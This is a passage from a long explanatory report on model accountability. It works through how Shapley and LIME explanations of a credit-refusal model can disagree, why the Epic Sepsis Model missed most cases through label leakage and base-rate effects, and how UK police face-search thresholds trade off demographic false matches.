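The lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. Debt and missed payments interact, because each missed payment increases how much every dollar of debt lowers the score. The applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two missed payments, so the score is 40 − 10 × 3 = 10, and the lender refuses the loan.

We can compare the applicant with two people. The first barely qualified for a loan, with an income of 45, a debt of 15 and no missed payments, for a score of 30. The second is typical of everyone who applies, with an income of 60, a debt of 8 and one missed payment, for a score of 44. The table gives the model's score for every combination of the applicant's values and each comparison person's.

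| Features with the applicant's values | Score, others from the just-approved person | Score, others from the typical person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 44 |
| Income | 25 | 24 |
| Debt | 35 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 36 |
| Income and debt | 30 | 20 |
| Income and missed payments | −5 | 16 |
| Debt and missed payments | 15 | 30 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when it holds one feature and 1/3 when it holds two. Against the just-approved person, the Shapley value of missed payments is therefore

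1/3 × (0 − 30) + 1/6 × (−5 − 25) + 1/6 × (15 − 35) + 1/3 × (10 − 30) = −25.

The same arithmetic gives the other values.

| Feature | Against the just-approved person | Against the typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −20 |
| Debt | +10 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −25 | −9 |
| Total | −20 | −34 |

Each column adds up exactly to the gap between the two people's scores, which is one of the method's attractions. But the main reason for the refusal changes with the comparison, even though the model and the applicant stay the same and the arithmetic is right both times. The applicant's main problem is missed payments when compared with the just-approved person, but income when compared with the typical person. Debt helps the applicant in the first comparison and hurts in the second.

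American lenders appear free to make either comparison. The CFPB's interpretation accepts various methods of choosing reasons and describes two. One compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. The interpretation seems to be written for scorecards, where each factor earns its own points. In the invented model, debt has no points of its own because its effect depends on missed payments. Shapley values still give each factor a number, but the lender's choice of comparison determines which factor the letter lists first.

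Neither column shows what the applicant could do next. Any one of three changes would have raised the score to 30: no missed payments, an income of $60,000, or a debt of about $3,300. The applicant can't undo the missed payments and is unlikely to raise a $40,000 income by half. Paying off about $6,700 of debt is the most realistic option, but a letter based on the just-approved comparison would not mention debt, because by that measure it counts in the applicant's favour.

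Statements about what would have produced a different result are called counterfactual explanations, and the Court of Justice described something very similar. They don't depend on comparing the applicant with another person, but they let the lender choose which of many possible changes to mention, and some of these are useless to the applicant. Górski gives the example of telling a 55-year-old that a 50-year-old applicant would have got the loan, and distinguishes this from "actionable recourse", such as advice to cancel some credit cards.

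Real SHAP calculations usually average over many comparison applicants. The number of mixtures doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million. Software therefore samples the mixtures or uses shortcuts that are exact for models built from decision trees. Some mixtures describe people who could hardly exist, such as someone with three missed payments who has never borrowed, and the model's score for them may mean very little. Filling in the missing features with values that plausibly go together avoids this problem, but it changes the Shapley values again.

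### LIME

LIME, published in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, obtains the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Close to the refused applicant, the invented model behaves as if each extra $1,000 of income adds 1 point, each extra $1,000 of debt subtracts 3, and each missed payment subtracts 10. LIME would therefore report debt as a negative, whereas SHAP with the just-approved comparison reported it as a positive. The results differ because LIME estimates the effect of small changes to the applicant's own figures, while SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison score. LIME's explanation can also vary from one run to the next because the copies are altered at random. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026), a paper on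 governing explanations, remarks that a compliance officer can hardly defend a reason for refusal that depends on the random seed.

### How often explanations disagree

This kind of disagreement is also common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and found that most ran into it in their daily work. The team then applied several popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on tables, text and images, including a well-known German credit dataset. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, in what order, or whether they raised or lowered the prediction. When shown conflicting explanations, many practitioners chose between them by ad hoc rules, such as trusting the method they already preferred.

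Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, but two reputable explanation methods can produce different reasons. A lender that runs several tools and picks the most convenient answer might be hard to catch, because each answer would have some support.

The most relevant test of these tools in lending had more encouraging results. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a study by the non-profit research centre with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. Seven companies that sell machine-learning tools took part, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and the researchers also examined open-source methods. The underwriting models ranged from logistic regression, the traditional statistical method, to boosted trees and neural networks. The researchers tested the tools on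 writing individual refusal notices, managing the risk of discrimination, and general model governance, all of which lenders have to do.

The basic question for refusal notices was fidelity, meaning whether the features a tool identified drove the model's prediction. One way to check is to alter those features and see whether the prediction changes more than it does after altering randomly chosen features. Some tools gave reliable information about key aspects of a model's behaviour, but none did best on every task. The results depended on choosing a tool that suited the model and on understanding how the features related to each other.

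These findings are compatible with Krishna and colleagues' results. Tools that vary in quality will disagree, and a lender can remove some of the disagreement by testing the tools and discarding the bad ones. Testing can't resolve the kind of disagreement in the worked example, where both answers would pass a fidelity test because both name features that move the score. FinRegLab's funders included JPMorgan Chase, and some of the participants sell the tools, but a vendor would not have wanted the finding that no tool was best in every case.

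The study also found that automated searches through many alternative models reduced racial disparities more than the traditional approach, in which lenders find the features that contribute most to the disparities and then remove or adjust them. The models found by searching were also more accurate, and the search didn't need to start from an explanation of how any of them worked.

A later paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), proves that several popular methods give uninformative explanations of complex models, meaning that the explanations don't narrow down the range of models that could have produced them. This is true of SHAP even if one knows that the model is a decision tree. In the worked example, a great many different formulas would yield −5, +10 and −25 for this applicant, so one can infer very little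 from those numbers about how the model would treat the next applicant. The result matters most to auditors, and may not matter to an applicant who only wants to know about one refusal.

SmarterArticles' essay describes another 2026 paper, by three researchers in Germany, which shows that people can't use the most popular methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. Suppose one of the missed payments in the example belongs to somebody with a similar name. The Shapley value of missed payments is still −25, because the model used the false record. The applicant needs to see the record itself. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 comes closer to meeting this need. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and offer a way to correct mistakes.

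Górski goes further and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance that doesn't help the borrower. On this view, a statement that age contributed 40% towards a rejection describes how the system reached its answer, but not whether the lender was entitled to reject the application. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well. The argument draws on law and on experience of building such systems, and the paper doesn't test whether borrowers would be better off.

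Górski is right that a factor's weight can't show that using it was fair. But a justification written afterwards may have nothing to do with the model. A lender could refuse someone because of a pattern nobody understands, then write a plausible paragraph about affordability. The American rule that reasons must match the factors actually scored is crude, but it forbids this. A justification is useful only if it comes with an accurate account of the model.

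### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should avoid the problem by not using opaque models. She says an explanation produced afterwards can't match the model completely, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for 10% of people, and no one can easily tell which ones.

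This is a strong argument against LIME, which substitutes a simpler formula for the original model. It is weaker against exact Shapley values, which are true statements about the original model. However, they leave out most of the model, and the lender can choose the comparison behind them to suit itself.

Rudin also claims that interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data come in a table of meaningful features, as credit data do. Such models include short scorecards, small decision trees, and additive models that draw one curve per feature and sum the results. Rudin reasons partly that many models often fit the same dataset with nearly equal accuracy, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin sees this as an opportunity to pick a model that people can read, whereas D'Amour and colleagues, who called it underspecification, treated it as a danger.

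Evidence from lending mostly suggests that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes, though they are sometimes less accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams in a contest to build a black box from home-equity loan data and then explain it. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes how Rudin's team at Duke University submitted an interpretable model instead, after finding that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes. That result comes from one dataset, and the team had set out to show that a black box was unnecessary.

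In *Cost of Explainability in AI*, Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas (2023) compared black-box and interpretable models on more than 50,000 real credit exposures. The best black-box model earned 15 to 20 basis points more a year than the best interpretable model. On a loan book of $1 billion, that is $1.5 million to $2 million a year, which is small relative to the book but enough to explain why a lender would hesitate to use the interpretable one.

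There is also a social argument for complex models. FinRegLab notes that about 20% of American adults, and almost 30% of Black and Hispanic consumers, have too little credit history for the most widely used scores. Models that can handle more varied data might let lenders approve some of these people. But much of that benefit could come from the new data itself, which an interpretable model can also use.

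On balance, a lender that chooses an opaque model for ordinary consumer credit should be able to show what it gains. If the gain is a fraction of a percentage point, applicants seem to have little reason to accept worse explanations. Interpretable models still have problems. Amsterdam's welfare model proved biased, and the invented credit model's leading reason depended on the comparison, even though the model fits on one line. But with a readable model, the lender can say that the two missed payments made the applicant's debt count three times over. That explanation is more useful than either column of Shapley values, and anyone can check it.

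### Explanations across a whole portfolio

A lender that makes thousands of decisions a week needs to explain individual refusals and also to know whether its explanations are still good. Ordinary monitoring doesn't show whether they are, because it tracks accuracy and changes in the data. Pathak's October 2026 paper calls these two tasks explanation generation and explanation governance. Installing SHAP handles only the first.

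Pathak's example is a fraud detector at an unnamed financial company. Auditors asked why the system had blocked a particular payment. The company had SHAP and LIME, and the model's accuracy had stayed at about 98% all year, but the staff could not give an explanation that met the required standard.

Pathak proposes scoring a sample of 500 decisions each week. Each score combines how much of the prediction the top eight features account for, whether SHAP and LIME rank the features alike, and whether similar decisions continue to receive similar explanations. Pathak's measure is the share of decisions that fall below a minimum score. In the case study, this share rose from 11% at launch to 23% on the day of the audit. According to Pathak, this was mainly because customers had begun to make payments more often than they did in the training data.

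Pathak also claims that the failure was predictable six months ahead, but the paper's figures don't support this. A rise of 12 percentage points over 51 weeks is about 0.24 points a week, while the forecast uses 0.8, and the final 23% is below the 25% limit that the company supposedly breached. The scoring is also questionable because it penalises disagreement between SHAP and LIME. The two can disagree about a borrower's debt without either being wrong, and agreement between them doesn't make their answer useful.

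The distinction is sound, and it matters for lenders. Suppose a lender refreshes its comparison group every quarter, and a recession changes who applies. Two people with identical finances, applying three months apart, could receive different main reasons for refusal from the same unchanged model. A change-control system that records only new versions of the model would not record this change. The lender would also need to keep the comparison group and the explanation method under version control, and rerun a fixed set of old applications whenever either one changes. The expert in Vienna wanted a similar check for a single customer, and asked for a year of scores to compare with the disputed one.

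## A hospital sepsis alarm that missed most cases

A model can fail even when people can read its formula. Hundreds of American hospitals used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis. It was a logistic regression, and its developer says customers could see the whole formula. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

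Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the patient's own organs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Sepsis is difficult to recognize early because fever and a fast heart rate have many other causes, so an alarm that alerted staff even an hour sooner could save lives.

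### Adoption on the developer's figures

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic built its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital decides which score triggers an alert.

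Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The wide adoption of Epic's sepsis model was poor evidence that it worked, because hospitals had little independent information to judge it by. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes the Michigan researchers' complaint that Epic's performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Nobody had published an independent validation before 2021, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Many models of this kind had never gone through review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical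 devices, MedCity News (2021) reported. Epic had also paid some hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt the model, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Transparency* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas.

### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. A case counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the record contained a relevant diagnosis code along with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

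The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figure. The following table uses the published counts, with alerts set to trigger at a score of 6.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). It raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations, and 12% of those alerts were correct.

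Only 183 of the 843 patients the alarm caught were not already getting timely treatment, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose antibiotics were late. Ethics Unwrapped describes these 183 as 7% of the cases that clinicians missed, but they are 7% of all the sepsis cases. It also calls the 63% an accuracy rate, but the model classified 80% of hospitalisations correctly. A model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

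### Why most alerts were false

With a sensitivity of 0.33, a false positive rate of 0.17 (one minus the specificity) and a base rate of 0.07, the positive predictive value is

0.33 × 0.07 / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 0.0231 / 0.1812 ≈ 0.13,

or about one alert in eight. The unrounded base rate of 6.6% gives the study's 12%. As with the bank's fraud model, the result moves with the base rate even if both error rates stay fixed.

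| Share of patients with sepsis | Share of alerts that are right | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1 in 26 |
| 7% | 13% | 1 in 8 |
| 20% | 33% | 1 in 3 |

Because the base rate of sepsis is 7%, either doubling the model's sensitivity or halving its false positive rate would raise the share of correct alerts to only 23%.

In practice the error rates vary between hospitals. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other serious illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. At a hospital with many sepsis cases, the higher base rate would raise the share of alarms that are correct, but the model's weaker ability to rank septic patients above others would lower it. The hospital can't work out the net effect from another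 hospital's figures, so it has to test the model on its own patients.

Frequent false alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which staff get so used to alerts that they stop responding. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at another large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model. If an alarm flags a third of sepsis cases and staff read a random 13% of its alerts, they would see alerts for about 4% of sepsis cases.

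### Learning from the doctors' suspicions

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ largely because they measure different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

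The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The next calculation, at 10:15, includes the antibiotics and pushes the score above 6. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The score would count as a warning 45 minutes in advance, even though the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect using data from 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-offs. The strictest cut-off included only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture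 or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis).

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. This matters because in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians acted before the patient met the criteria.

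An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, so leakage doesn't account for the whole drop. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's model could be because sepsis is harder to predict early. Even so, the simple model did slightly better than Epic's at the stage when a warning would have been useful.

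The model also missed most cases outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study had tested a hypothetical configuration. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

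The last point is fair, although the benefit came with nearly 7,000 alerts. The complaint about the threshold is weak. Kamran and colleagues note that Epic itself recommended a setting between 5 and 8, and a higher setting would have missed more cases than the two-thirds already missed. A different setting would not have improved the AUC either, because the AUC covers every possible threshold.

Epic also said that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. If so, opacity was not the main obstacle, because a hospital could have found antibiotics among the inputs and asked whether the alert would come before or after a doctor prescribed them. Bank validators ask this sort of question when they review conceptual soundness, but many hospitals install sepsis tools without validating the tools themselves.

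Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that other organisations had tested the same model in clinical settings and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic had redesigned the model by the time the study appeared.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. It also replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are much harder to interpret. Because Epic made these changes together, nobody can tell from the results which one helped most.

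*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the model's threshold at each one so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
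| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed the old model at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. Better technical work had also fixed much of the leakage problem. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, version 2's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

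But the table also shows how poorly results transfer between hospitals. A larger share of alerts were correct at MetroHealth than at Michigan because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. The difference in sepsis rates alone would have had the opposite effect, since sepsis was far less common at MetroHealth. A threshold of 35 caught 60% of cases at MetroHealth but would have caught far fewer at Michigan, where catching 60% took a threshold of 14.

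Some of the figures also overstate the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a standard blood count is not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one, and at Michigan these made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there would be 42% instead of 60%. Many of these patients were probably ill on arrival, when no model could have given much warning, but hospitals still need to identify them.

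In 2024, Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores. It scored patients in 198,494 encounters. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUC was 0.89, and at a threshold of 9 it caught 82% of cases and 11% of its alerts were correct. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, applied to the same patients and scores, only 6% or 7% of alerts were correct, depending on the definition.

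The many easy cases raised the overall AUC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and most of these visits were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test and report no significant loss of performance before treatment. That holds for scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but under the Sepsis-3 definition the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Doctors often order that test because they already suspect sepsis, so some of the new model's apparent performance may still come from the doctors' own suspicions.

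The remaining problem is false alarms. Staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make any alert more likely to be right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 when evaluators judged each patient by a single score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The second method is closer to the work of a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it arrives.

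Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 for live predictions.

### Do patients benefit?

None of these studies measured whether the alarm saved lives, and there is little evidence that Epic's own model does. Dutta and colleagues describe one before-and-after study of the original version, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. However, the study identified patients by billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

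Some other tools have better evidence. A study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so the patients who got a fast response may have differed in other ways. Staff evaluated almost 90% of the alerts, compared with 6% to 45% for most systems, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The developers had worked with nurses and doctors from the start to fit the system into their routines.

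The FDA cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS, on 30 April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. This type of clearance means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It doesn't require proof that the device reduces deaths.

Randomised trials give stronger evidence, and their results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial with 598 emergency patients. A warning in the record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal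 Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) reports a trial of decision support for septic shock that found practically no difference (39.0% against 38.9%).

The largest benefits may not require a sophisticated model. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that a Saudi-led trial of electronic screening on hospital wards found lower in-hospital mortality at 90 days than with no screening. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) studied three English hospital groups that had introduced sepsis screening tools, some of them digital versions of paper checklists. After adjustment for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in two of the three. Much seems to depend on who receives the alert, whether they have time to examine the patient and how quickly the drugs arrive.

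### What monitoring would have had to measure

Ordinary monitoring might not have caught the original model's failure. A hospital that compared each patient's highest score over the whole stay with the final diagnosis would have calculated an AUC of 0.87 and seen nothing wrong. A check for changes in the input data would also have missed the problem, because the model had relied on clinicians' orders from the beginning.

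To notice the failure, the hospital would have had to record when each alert fired and when staff first acted, then count the patients for whom the alert came first. To find missed cases, it would have needed doctors to review a sample of records from patients with no alert, since billing codes and treatment orders mostly reflect the cases that somebody recognised. It would also have had to track how many alerts each nurse received, how many led to an examination, and whether treatment came sooner as a result. Most of this requires clinicians' time as well as software.

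Even then, a working alarm changes the data that the hospital uses to judge it. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. A false alarm can also count as a correct prediction, because under Sepsis-3 a patient with organ dysfunction has sepsis only if staff suspected an infection. Researchers infer that suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason.

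In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis if nobody saw the alerts. The model flags 60 of them and 120 other patients. When staff do see the alerts, early treatment prevents 30 cases, and extra orders cause 30 other flagged patients to count as septic.

| | Recorded sepsis cases | Share of alerts recorded as right | Share of recorded cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the alerts | 100 | 33% | 60% |
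| Treatment prevents 30 cases | 70 | 17% | 43% |
| Extra orders add 30 cases | 130 | 50% | 69% |
| Both happen | 100 | 33% | 60% |

The alarm's figures are worst when it only helps patients and best when it only causes unnecessary treatment. When it does both, the figures are the same as for an alarm that nobody sees.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated their results. They are partly reassured that sepsis rates stayed the same after version 2 went live, but the last row of the table shows that two large effects can cancel out and leave the rate unchanged. Their better argument is that every site had already been using alerts from the old model, so staff behaviour probably changed little.

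Retraining can make the distortion worse. If the hospital retrains the model on records in which successful treatment appears as a false alarm, the new version will give lower scores to patients like those the old one helped. A team that retrains whenever measured performance drops could cause this while following its procedures correctly.

A silent trial avoids the problem, but only until the alerts go live. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) instead estimates what would have happened to later patients without the alarm, using models trained on patients from before clinicians could see the scores. This works only if nothing else about the hospital or its patients has changed in the meantime.

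The most reliable solution is to keep a comparison group. A hospital can introduce the alarm ward by ward in random order, as the Saudi-led trial did, or continue to withhold alerts for a small random share of patients. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once staff believe the alarm works, and the four health systems in the 2026 study decided they could not switch theirs off for a silent comparison. The 2021 Michigan study excluded hospitalisations in which the alerts could have reached staff. Epic called the test hypothetical, and the exclusion did make it so, but it also kept the alerts from altering the results.

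## Police face searches and the threshold that was put back

Epic left each hospital to decide which sepsis score should trigger an alert. British police leaders had to make a similar choice for the whole country in 2024, when they learned that their face-search software made more false matches in searches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the problem, but lowered it again the next month because officers were getting too few names.

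### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The Police National Database (PND), which lets forces across the UK share their records, went live in 2011 after an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls. It later gained a face-search function. The database holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people in police detention, and forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. Cognitec supplies the software and released the current version in 2020, according to Biometric Update's news summary page *National Physical Laboratory*.

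A search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares the face with every reference image in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns the reference images with the highest scores, known as candidates. Police can adjust the maximum number of candidates and the face-match threshold, which is the lowest score a candidate may have. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

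Unless a threshold allows it to return an empty list, the software always returns somebody, even if police have never photographed the person in the still. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that both photographs show the same person. As with the fraud alerts, the chance that a candidate is the right person also depends on a base rate, which here is the share of searches in which the person in the still is in the database.

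### The laboratory's results

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office and described the work in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025). The 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, posed for custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary camera shots and selfies. The reference database contained about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

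The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a reference image in the database. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who had no image in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of those searches that returned anyone.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results at different thresholds.

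| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

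At a threshold of 0.8, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned someone else. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. By age, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

The ratio between Black and White women, about 100 to 1, is very imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and the figure for White people is so low that it could come from a single volunteer. But the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

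These rates describe the person in the probe image, but a false match harms someone else. If police search for a Black woman who isn't in the database, the software may return a different woman who is, making her a possible suspect. The people at risk are therefore those whose photographs police already hold.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives in the test but missed 8% of true matches. It found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects, so removing the gap between groups in false positives had opened one in missed matches. A similar conflict between definitions of fairness arose with Amsterdam's welfare model. The laboratory considers a missed match to have little impact on the person in the probe image, which is true of a suspect but less true of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

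The mix of people police search for also affects who appears on the lists. The laboratory calculated the effect of matching the mix of probe images to recent arrests. White men made up 69% of the arrests it counted, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 29% of the top false candidates. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but would be 27% of those candidates, and Black women made up 1% of arrests but would be 9%. This calculation still used the evenly balanced test database, which differs from the real one.

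### From the test to real searches

The volunteers' pictures were much better than most of the images police work with. Each face was in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police often have only a frame from a security camera, dashcam or doorbell. The reference images can be poor too. In Scotland, the biometrics commissioner and police inspectors found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. True matches tend to score lower when images are poor, so a strict threshold would probably miss more of them in practice than in the test.

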